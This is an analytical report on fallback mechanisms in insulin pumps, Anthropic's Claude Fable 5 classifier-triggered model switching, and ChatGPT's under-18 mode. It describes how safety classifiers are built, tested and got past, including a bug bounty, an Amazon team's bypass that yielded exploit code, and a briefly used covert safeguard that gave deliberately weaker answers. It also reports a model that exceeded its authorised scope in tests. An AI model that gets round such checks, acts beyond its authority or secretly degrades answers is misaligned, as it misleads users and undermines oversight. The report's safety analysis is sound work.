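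The FDA's special controls require an algorithm to operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds, such as a glucose reading of −5 mmol/L. This requirement wouldn't cover a reading of 12 mmol/L when the true value is 9, since both are ordinary values for someone with diabetes. The controls reduce the risk of such errors by generally limiting the algorithm to glucose data from monitors that the FDA has cleared for use in automated insulin delivery.

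A time limit can also miss a poor connection. If the signal is so weak that only one reading in three arrives, the algorithm gets a new value every 15 minutes, and a 20-minute limit never triggers the fallback. This may be acceptable while glucose is steady, but after a meal or during exercise, glucose can change a good deal in 15 minutes.

When the tube is blocked, the sensor still works and shows glucose rising, so the algorithm increases the dose, but none of the extra insulin reaches the body. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner* reports that the Omnipod 5 reverts to manual mode if the user's glucose has been high for a set time. The FDA similarly recommends warning the user when a device has delivered at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its goal. Switching to the preset rate can't help, because the fallback uses the same pump and tube. Only the alarm helps, by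 prompting the user to replace the tube or inject insulin.

### Returning to automatic dosing

The Omnipod 5 resumes automated delivery after a single valid reading. The automatic return helps users who are asleep, because they would otherwise stay on the preset rate until morning. The 20-minute limit keeps the system from switching modes every time a reading is lost.

The risk in resuming automated delivery is that the user may have injected insulin during the gap. Suppose the person in the earlier example measures 15 mmol/L with a finger-prick while the sensor is out and injects 3 units with an insulin pen. Half an hour later the sensor returns and shows 14.5, because most of the injection has yet to act. An algorithm with no record of the injection might deliver almost 3 more units. Together, the two doses could lower glucose by about 17 mmol/L, from a starting level of only 15. The algorithm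 would cut its dose as the readings fell, but it could not remove the insulin already delivered.

The FDA guidance recommends that, before automation resumes, a device ask the user about any treatment they gave. This conflicts with automatic recovery at night, when the user may not answer. A device could resolve the conflict by resuming at once with a low maximum dose, then lifting the limit once the user replies or enough time has passed for an unrecorded injection to wear off.

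### Whether the patient can take over

To take over, a user has to notice the alarm, measure their glucose, work out a dose and restore the sensor. FDA's special controls require a study showing that an intended user can use the device safely. For fallbacks that need a user to respond, the guidance recommends checking that users can perform the expected tasks, and considering their reaction time, training and access to the controls.

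Tests overstate how well people respond to a fallback when participants are awake in a test room and waiting for an alarm. The guidance notes that some errors appear only in realistic use, and recommends collecting data during clinical studies when real faults start a fallback. It also warns of skill degradation. Someone whose algorithm has set nearly every dose for two years may have forgotten how to set one, and may have to relearn when the sensor first fails, possibly at 3 a.m.

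The preset rate gives a sleeping user some time before glucose falls too low. If the rate is 25 per cent too high, glucose falls by an estimated 0.56 mmol/L an hour, using the earlier formula. A user who starts at 7 mmol/L reaches 3.9 after about five and a half hours, so one who misses an alarm at midnight could be low before dawn. A user who starts at 5 reaches 3.9 in two hours. Insulin still active from a late dinner could shorten both times.

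Designers can use this margin to decide how urgently to wake someone. If every lost signal sets off a loud alarm, users will lose sleep over faults that often fix themselves, and some may silence the alarms or switch off the automation, as pilots did with over-sensitive equipment. If the last reading was high and steady, the pump could change the dose quietly after 20 minutes and sound the alarm later. If the last reading was low or falling rapidly, the alarm should sound at once.

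The UN vehicle rules require a car to check that its fallback user is ready before handing over control. FDA's special controls don't require an equivalent check for insulin delivery. If the user doesn't acknowledge an alert, a pump could still respond by calling a second person, or by lowering the basal rate if the last glucose readings were falling.

Young children can't take over, so the fallback user is a parent, who may be asleep in another room, or a teacher who has never set a dose. Small children also need so little insulin that an error of a fraction of a unit matters. The special controls require the label to rule out use in children except where clinical data or other information shows it is safe for them. This is a form of suppression that the manufacturer can lift for one age group at a time by providing evidence.

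A hospital patient may be sedated or too ill to respond, and the preset insulin rate used at home may no longer be suitable. Steroids can sharply raise the need for insulin, and fasting before surgery can lower it. According to the guidance, safe measures differ between patient groups, settings and ways of working, so a test on healthy adults at home doesn't show that the same fallback is safe on a ward. Staff can take over more reliably than a sleeping patient if they know the pump and hear its alarm. But a nurse responsible for many patients may still face a queue, as Waymo's remote staff did, and may never hear an alarm that sounds only on the patient's own phone.

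## Claude Fable 5 and the switch to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, a language model that the US company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, can fall back because of what a user requests, even when every part of it works. If a user asks for help breaking into a computer network, for example, a weaker Anthropic model answers instead. An insulin pump, by contrast, falls back because it has lost information about its user.

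The fallback allowed Anthropic to release this class of model more widely. In April it had given a predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic also worried that such models could help people develop biological weapons. It offers the model behind Fable 5 to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed.

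### How the switch works

Safety classifiers detect the trigger for the switch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If it flags a conversation as suspicious, a separate language model checks the conversation too. The system uses both results to determine whether to block Fable 5. Most harmless conversations therefore skip the slower second check.

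According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memories and content from connected services. This closes the gap that checking only users' messages would leave, but it also means people can trigger the fallback without asking for anything dangerous. Someone who wants a summary of a folder may get the weaker model because one file in it describes malware.

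When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's apps rerun it in the same conversation on a model from the company's less capable Opus line. The classifiers can also stop an answer partway through. If a developer's application is displaying the text as it arrives, the weaker model can continue from the partial answer. Otherwise, the weaker model starts again without seeing the partial answer.

A provider could instead keep the same model and limit what it reveals, as OpenAI does with safe completions. Anthropic's switch to a weaker model relies less on the stronger model's judgement, but it works only if the weaker model's answer to the same request can't do much damage.

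### Which requests switch and which stop

Anthropic has since extended the mechanism to newer models. The table shows how its apps handle flagged requests, according to its help pages, which include information from September 2026. "Dual-use" work could serve a beneficial or a harmful purpose, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a security flaw.

| Subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
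|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Switch to Opus 4.8 | Switch to Opus 4.8 | Switch to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | Switch to Opus 5 | Switch to Opus 5 | No switch; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
| Developing frontier language models | Switch to an Opus model (Opus 4.8 in June) | Switch to Opus 5 | No classifier for this subject |
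| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Documents conflict | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries, so it doesn't switch models on biology. A toxicology question that makes Fable 5 switch may therefore get an ordinary answer if the user chose Opus 5 from the start.

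The classifiers for internal reasoning are meant to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. Anthropic's user help lists distillation attempts among the requests that can make Fable 5 switch. Its developer documentation recommends no fallback model for requests to reproduce the reasoning, so those requests are still refused. A tester who relied on only one document could report a fault when the system was behaving as the other describes.

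An outright block fits the aim here because Anthropic also wants to protect the Opus models' reasoning. The block covers only requests for the reasoning itself, such as asking the model to repeat it word for word, so users can still ask for an explanation of an answer.

### Notice and exit

The apps notify the user of the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, which they can do at any time.

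This exit condition is much looser than the one for a driverless vehicle because nobody has to confirm that the danger has passed. That is reasonable here because the classifiers check the conversation again, and the system may switch back to the weaker model if the flagged request is still there. Staying on the weaker model by default prevents repeated switching, but a student who asks one question about a virus, overlooks the notice and then spends an hour on statistics may get weaker help with the statistics for no safety reason.

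Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and the user can revise the request or send it to a weaker model.

Anthropic also runs verification programmes for professionals in cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which approved organisations get fewer restrictions on some models. A better classifier can't fully replace these programmes, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may both need to grow the same pathogen, and may describe the work in the same words.

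### Developers have to configure the fallback

Companies build products on Anthropic's models through its programming interface (API). By default, a refused request returns a response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and another model answers only if the developer has arranged it. In the simplest arrangement, Anthropic chooses the fallback model for each category. Developers can also name up to three models themselves, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

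The setting applies only to the request that includes it. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that retry buttons and helper agents often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. A user might then get a useful answer from the weaker model on the first attempt and a bare refusal after pressing "retry". Ordinary error monitoring misses this because a refusal technically counts as a successful response. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately, with an alert when the two counts diverge.

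The fallback also needs spare capacity. If the weaker model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the API returns the refusal. Suppose a health website sends 1,000 requests a minute and 2 per cent of them normally switch. The website then needs capacity for 20 requests a minute on the weaker model. During an outbreak of an unfamiliar virus, 10 per cent might switch, and with the same limit 80 requests a minute would go unanswered. Waymo's fallback failed in a similar way when a blackout caused hundreds of cars to request help at once.

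Once a conversation has switched, the API normally sends later requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour, if they include the fallback setting. This avoids paying for a check that would probably fail again.

Customers may also pay for false triggers. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that it blocked before any output. By September it charged for such blocks in biology, frontier model development and the extraction of reasoning, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get past the safeguards. It says these categories have its lowest rates of false triggers. Blocks for cybersecurity remain free, which suggests that a larger share of them are mistaken, but Anthropic gives no figures for any category.

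### How often the fallback starts

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average includes people who use the model for emails or spreadsheets, so it is a poor guide to how often a biologist or a security engineer would trigger them. Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity work.

Some ordinary technical work triggers the fallback often too. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 practical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. In Anthropic's test, 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts switched to Opus 4.8 and stayed there until the end. The average scores were:

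- Mythos 5, without these safeguards: 88.0 per cent
- Fable 5, with the fallback: 84.3 per cent
- Opus 4.8: 82.7 per cent

Fable 5 kept only 1.6 points of the stronger model's 5.3-point lead, even though almost four-fifths of its attempts never switched. The stronger model may have been most helpful on the attempts that did switch. Handing over a half-finished task may also cause errors. Chance could explain part of the gap, because a difference of two or three points can arise at random with about 445 attempts per model.

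Anthropic has published less about missed triggers. The most informative figure comes from ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working exploits. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so they missed fewer than 1 per cent. But they took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt, which could last 300 turns. A count of missed triggers does not distinguish a flag on turn 27 from one on turn 1, although the stronger model has done more of the work by turn 27. In its launch tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks when the classifiers blocked it, which suggests that the early turns achieved little.

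Those tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards. To test evasion, Anthropic relied on outside experts and a bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

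None of this shows what share of dangerous requests get through in everyday use. Anthropic could estimate that share because it keeps all traffic to this class of model for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and false triggers. An auditor could examine a random sample of conversations that did not switch and count those that should have. This would provide the independent check that a log of fallbacks can't, but someone would have to read private conversations.

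### The August change to biology

When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice. The classifiers had a wide safety margin, so they also blocked requests that were very probably harmless. Building more precise classifiers would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

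Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, prepared new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that the update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own testing. Fable 5 can now explain lab results and symptoms and help health professionals with clinical tasks. It still switches to the weaker model for requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development.

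The 85 per cent figure measures the drop in how often the classifier triggers. If 1,000 requests switched to the weaker model before the update, about 150 would switch after it, but the figure doesn't show whether the other 850 were all harmless. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no missed-trigger rate for either version. If the old classifier missed 1 per cent of dangerous requests and the new one missed 3 per cent, three times as many would get through, and the drop in fallbacks could still be about 85 per cent.

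### What evaluators have to record

The switch complicates any test of the model, because the model named in the request may not be the one that answers. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how its testing software, Inspect, handles this. Without a configured fallback, a refused task typically scores zero, and testers can't tell from the score whether the model was unable to do the task or a classifier stopped it. With a fallback, the score may combine the work of two models.

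An evaluator therefore needs to record at least the following for each task:

- the model requested and the model that produced each answer
- whether a fallback was configured, and which models it allowed
- how many requests switched, and at what point in the task
- any final refusal and its category
- the date of the test

The date of a test matters because the classifiers change while the model's name stays the same. A biology test of Fable 5 in June measured mostly Opus 4.8, but the same test in September could measure mostly Fable 5.

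When the API sends a later request straight to the weaker model, the answer contains no handover marker, so an evaluator has to check the usage record to detect the switch. UK AISI reports that an answer from a fallback model doesn't include the category of the original refusal, but Anthropic's documentation shows the category in the handover marker. An evaluator who wants to count biology and cyber switches separately should therefore first confirm that the data include the category.

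### The hidden safeguard against AI development

Fable 5 originally had one safeguard designed to work without the user's knowledge. It covered requests about building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage from the first version of the system card. The passage listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs ("steering vectors"), and making small trained changes to the model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

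The effect on those organisations might not have been negligible, even though the overall numbers are small. If 0.1 per cent of customers received all of the weakened answers and sent an average amount of traffic, about 30 per cent of their requests would have been affected. AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer, which would lower the share.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the covert loss of access "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier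 research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared the restriction would slow work on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Secrecy also makes each false trigger more harmful. An engineer who gets a refusal can use another tool, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may conclude that a good idea doesn't work, or build on the faulty advice. They also can't report an error they don't know about. Outside evaluators wouldn't be able to tell whether a low score on AI research reflected the safeguard or the model's ability.

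Anthropic restricted this work partly because it was concerned about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company wanted to protect the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so that it could launch quickly with very few false triggers, according to a statement reproduced in a later post by Willison (2026). It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build, while a hidden one can be narrower. This argument is partly convincing, because an attacker who sees the switch knows immediately that the attempt has failed. But nobody outside the company could have checked whether false triggers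 were rare.

Weakening one ability is also technically difficult. According to the system card, early prototypes of this approach caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, along with signs of apparent distress. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase those signs.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, one day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false triggers as it refined the classifiers.

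The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the hidden version a serious mistake but accepts that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help competitors build frontier models. Making the restriction visible resolves the complaint about deception but not Howard's complaint about unequal access, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

### Why Fable 5 was suspended

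Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a legal limit on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

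The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. They had used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that demonstrated an exploit.

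Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed no special ability. In the company's tests, many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this conclusion, though anyone with the report and access to the models could repeat the comparison.

If Anthropic is right, the missed trigger made little difference. Had the classifiers worked, the request would have gone to Opus 4.8, which could do the same task unless its own safeguards stopped it. The danger of a missed trigger therefore depends on how much the two models differ on the task.

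Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By the company's own account of the incident, the task was low-risk and the weaker model could also perform it, so users got more false triggers for little gain in safety. A stronger argument for the change is that it restored access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

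The suspension shows how a restriction on some users can become a restriction on everyone when the developer cannot identify those users. The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to identify them, so it had to suspend the model for US citizens too. Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow bypass, so if one such bypass justified a recall, almost no frontier model could be released.

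### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal.

Anthropic's mechanism would be a poor answer to this problem. It is designed mainly for users who ask for something dangerous, whose requests give a classifier something to detect. But a model can exceed its authority while carrying out a harmless request. For example, a model asked to tidy a company's files might also change the access settings on a server, and nothing in the text of the request would indicate that.

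A fallback for this danger would have to monitor the model's actions and block forbidden ones before they took effect. The monitor would need an exact account of what each user had authorised, which people often leave incomplete even when they instruct each other. Switching to a weaker model afterwards wouldn't restore deleted files or retrieve data that had left the company.

Withholding the new model was therefore the sounder choice if OpenAI had no reliable monitor of this kind. Customers missed out on whatever benefits it offered but could keep using their existing models. The public can't judge how close the decision was without the test results, such as how often the model exceeded its authority and how serious the cases were.

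### Is the weaker model safe enough?

The calculation at the start assumed that a fallback does no harm itself. A language model can do some harm in fallback, so the calculation needs another term. Let *H* be the expected harm when the stronger model answers a dangerous request, *W* the harm when the weaker one does, and *m* the probability of a missed trigger. The expected harm per dangerous request is

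*m* × *H* + (1 − *m*) × *W*.

If *m* is 0.7 per cent, roughly the rate in ExploitBench, and *W* is a tenth of *H*, the total is 10.6 per cent of *H*, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from requests that switched correctly. Doubling the missed triggers raises the total to 11.3 per cent. If a more capable fallback model instead raises *W* to 15 per cent of *H*, the total is 15.6 per cent. These values of *W* are invented, and determined attackers would push *m* up, but the example shows why the choice of fallback model can matter more than a small improvement in the classifier.

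Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's own results show a smaller difference on some tasks:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards a working exploit | 78% | 40% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
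| BioMysteryBench, hard biology problems | 46.1 | 40 |

Opus 4.8 is much weaker than Fable 5 at building exploits but nearly as good at reproducing known flaws. The biology problems don't measure the ability to make weapons. In use, Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards and may refuse a request handed over from Fable 5.

Anthropic concludes only that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, and not that Fable 5 is safe. It inferred this from how consistently the classifiers fired, and the system card reports no cyber scores for Fable 5 with the fallback running. The launch tests used a mode that blocked Fable 5 without handing over to Opus 4.8. A direct test would measure the combined system, including cases in which the weaker model takes over after the stronger one has done part of the work.

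The comparison with a model already on sale also shifts as Anthropic releases better models, even though the harm from a weapon stays the same. In June the apps switched to "the most recent Claude Opus model", which was then Opus 4.8. By August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, which Anthropic says is better at biology than Opus 4.8.

The upgrade didn't give anyone a new ability, because anyone could already ask Opus 5 the same question directly. The important decision was to release Opus 5 with biology safeguards similar to its predecessor's. Anthropic justified this by comparing it with Fable 5, which it judged more capable of long, original research. That comparison doesn't establish how much help Opus 5 could give with a weapon. If each release only has to be weaker than the current best model, the permitted level of help can rise with every generation.

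Anthropic does not always use the newest Opus model as the fallback. Cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, even when they were made to Opus 5 or 5.5. On biology, Opus 5.5 switches to Opus 5 because its abilities have grown. A rule that always chose the newest Opus model would now send dangerous biology requests to a model Anthropic considers too capable to answer them.

A safer specification would name an approved fallback model for each subject and set a fixed limit on the help it may give. Before approving a replacement model, the provider would test it on the requests that had triggered the fallback, with its safeguards on and off, and have experts judge the answers against that limit. The provider would give the old model the same requests, so that it would notice if a routine software update included a general improvement in biology.

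## ChatGPT's under-18 mode for users of uncertain age

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, applies stricter rules to an account if OpenAI's software estimates that it could belong to someone under 18, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. Unlike Fable 5's fallback, this one depends on the user's estimated age, whatever the user asks for.

### How the mode developed

OpenAI announced the plan on 16 September 2025. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) already contains the main rule that users get the under-18 version when the company isn't confident about their age or has incomplete information. Adults can prove their age to leave it. The company's chief executive, Altman (2025), explained the reasoning the same day in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers but wanted adults to have as much freedom as possible. For example, he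 wanted ChatGPT to help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but refuse a teenager the same help.

Parental controls followed that month. In November OpenAI published its Teen Safety Blueprint, a policy paper on how AI companies should protect teenagers. On 18 December it added under-18 principles to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the principles cover users aged 13 to 17. The model should put their safety first, encourage them to seek support offline, and neither talk down to them nor treat them as adults. OpenAI describes these principles as intended behaviour, so tests can check whether the model follows them.

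OpenAI began the general rollout of its age predictor on consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union within weeks. On 18 August it relaunched the restricted version as ChatGPT for Teens, with new study tools and tighter limits on how human the chatbot may seem.

### What the predictor looks at

ChatGPT predicts a user's age from signals that include the general topics they talk about, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) also lists the age the user stated at sign-up. Specialists call this age inference, to distinguish it from checking a document or estimating age from a face. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* puts ChatGPT's system in the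 same category as YouTube's.

None of these signals proves a user's age. A night-shift nurse who is retaking school maths may look like a teenager, and a 16-year-old who writes software after midnight may look like an adult. Predictions can also change, so an account can move into or out of the under-18 mode long after its owner opened it. OpenAI gives no time limit for switching a minor's account to this mode, and no figure for how much doubt about a user's age is enough to trigger it.

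That second omission matters most for new accounts, which have no history, so the predictor has little besides the stated age. Read literally, the rule about incomplete information would put every new user in the under-18 version until they had built up a record or shown ID.

By the same reasoning, everyone who uses ChatGPT without an account should get the under-18 version, because they supply almost no information. But the help page describes prediction only for accounts, and doesn't specify which rules apply to logged-out visitors. When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky, researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, a US children's organisation, asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. If the logged-out version is less strict, any teenager can leave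 the fallback by logging out. A tester could check this in minutes by logging out and making requests that the teen version refuses.

### What changes in the restricted mode

The account stays active and the user can still study, write and ask questions. ChatGPT reduces several kinds of content, including:

- graphic violence
- viral challenges that encourage risky behaviour
- sexual, romantic or violent role play
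- depictions of self-harm
- material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It should also steer a user who wants a quick homework answer towards a step-by-step tutoring mode. OpenAI shows no adverts in the restricted mode. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and may receive alerts about some dangerous conversations.

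The under-18 mode uses the same underlying model. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. The fallback therefore limits what the model will do for the user, whereas Anthropic's fallback replaces the model.

### How an adult leaves

When a new prediction moves an adult's account into the restricted mode, ChatGPT notifies the user by email and in the app. The user can keep the restrictions or verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

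In January the company promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. But according to the help page, only adults moved to the under-18 mode by a new prediction can verify their age at any time. Others have to check whether the option is available for their account, and it may not be for someone who mistyped their year of birth at sign-up.

After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This is convenient for adults, but it makes some errors permanent. If a 16-year-old gets an older brother to take the selfie, or uses an account that a parent has verified, age prediction won't be running to catch the mistake. Fable 5's classifiers, by contrast, continue to check a conversation after the user has switched back.

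An account can also leave the mode because the system classifies its owner, rightly or wrongly, as an adult. A parent who notices an error cannot correct it directly, because only the teenager can verify their age, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. Correcting the error therefore depends on the teenager choosing to restore the restrictions.

### Why many of the flagged users are adults

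Suppose that 10 per cent of 1,000,000 accounts belong to minors, and that an age predictor flags 90 per cent of the minors and 5 per cent of the adults. It flags 90,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 adults, who make up a third of the 135,000 flagged accounts. Their share is this high despite the 5 per cent error rate because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

More generally, let *b* be the share of accounts that belong to minors, *d* the share of minors flagged and *f* the share of adults flagged. The share of flagged accounts that belong to adults is

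(1 − *b*)*f* / ((1 − *b*)*f* + *bd*).

If only 2 per cent of the accounts belonged to minors, as they might on a service for office workers, 73 per cent of the accounts flagged by the same predictor would belong to adults. The 10 per cent in the example is realistic for ChatGPT. According to one report, it had about 100 million weekly users under 18 in early 2026. By September, it had more than a billion weekly users of all ages.

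A predictor of this kind typically gives each account a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more minors but also more adults. All the rates in the table below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75,000 | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
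| Middle | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Low | 98,000 | 2,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle restricts 2.4 more adults for each extra minor caught. Lowering it from middle to low restricts about 17 more adults for each extra minor, because the remaining minors look most like adults. Choosing the under-18 version when in doubt implies a low threshold, and whether that is reasonable depends on how easily adults can get out of that version.

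The exit check also changes the totals. If two-thirds of the 45,000 adults in the middle row verify their age, 15,000 remain restricted. If 5 per cent of the flagged minors fool the check, 4,500 more minors are unrestricted, in addition to the 10,000 whom the predictor missed.

### The published error rate

The only public measured error rate for OpenAI's system came from a leak. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at times classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. Across 100 million under-18 users, that would be 12 million people. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* repeats the 12 per cent figure. Neither article gives the share of adults classified as minors. Without that second rate, the first means little,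 because a system that classified everyone as a minor would miss no minors.

ChatGPT has mistakenly put some adults in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from some of these adults, who regarded the identity check as an invasion of privacy. The complaints don't show how often the error occurs.

OpenAI has begun to add under-18 evaluations to its system cards. These test how its models respond to sensitive requests under the teen rules, but not whether the fallback starts for the right users. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* notes that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating chatbots' effects on children at the time of the January rollout. Neither the evaluations nor an open investigation provides an error rate for who is placed in the under-18 mode.

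The 12 per cent figure became more worrying because OpenAI planned an "adult mode" with erotic text chats, which its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed. In early March, the company postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems.

### Independent tests

In November 2025, before the age predictor's general rollout, testers from the Family Online Safety Institute found ChatGPT's account protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content", according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. Age prediction was supposed to stop the protections from being optional, because it doesn't rely on teenagers to give their real age.

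In September 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether ChatGPT would move accounts registered to adults to its teen version if the users seemed younger. Staff registered several accounts with an age of 19 and behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about locker combinations, puberty, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to the teen version or request age verification.

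In some replies, ChatGPT correctly stated that the user was 13. The information had reached the language model, but the system didn't act on it, as with the Cruise car's side camera.

If the predictor missed 12 per cent of minors and its errors were independent, it would miss all three accounts only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The accounts were not independent, however, because the same team ran them in the same way. They were also new, and a real 13-year-old rarely sends 1,000 messages in a week on prepared topics, so the predictor may have needed more time, or the pattern may not have resembled a child's. The test can't establish how many real teenagers the predictor misses, but it shows that a new user who claims to be 19 can start with the adult version and keep it for a week, which is hard to reconcile with defaulting to the safer version when information is incomplete.

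Results were mixed on accounts in teen mode. ChatGPT refused every request for explicit romantic or sexual role play. But when asked to act out a scene with someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, it declined and then began acting it out in the next sentence. Asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered in the role of a partner. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, largely because of how it handled users in crisis.

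The Youth AI Safety Institute let OpenAI check a draft of its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (web edition dated 7 October) for factual errors. According to the assessment, the institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it assesses. The institute says it has full editorial independence, and the severity of the rating gives no sign that the funding softened it.

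### Privacy and the cost to adults

Every user loses some privacy, flagged or not, because the predictor has to examine adults' behaviour to conclude that they are adults. Biometric Update objects that such a system gathers ever more data, which also helps to improve the predictor, and that OpenAI avoids plain words such as "biometrics" for the selfie check. But OpenAI already stores most users' conversations, so prediction is mainly a new use of existing data. Adults who dislike the prediction can end it by verifying their age, if the option is available, but they have to give Persona a selfie or an ID. Altman conceded that asking for ID is a privacy compromise for adults and called it a worthy trade-off.

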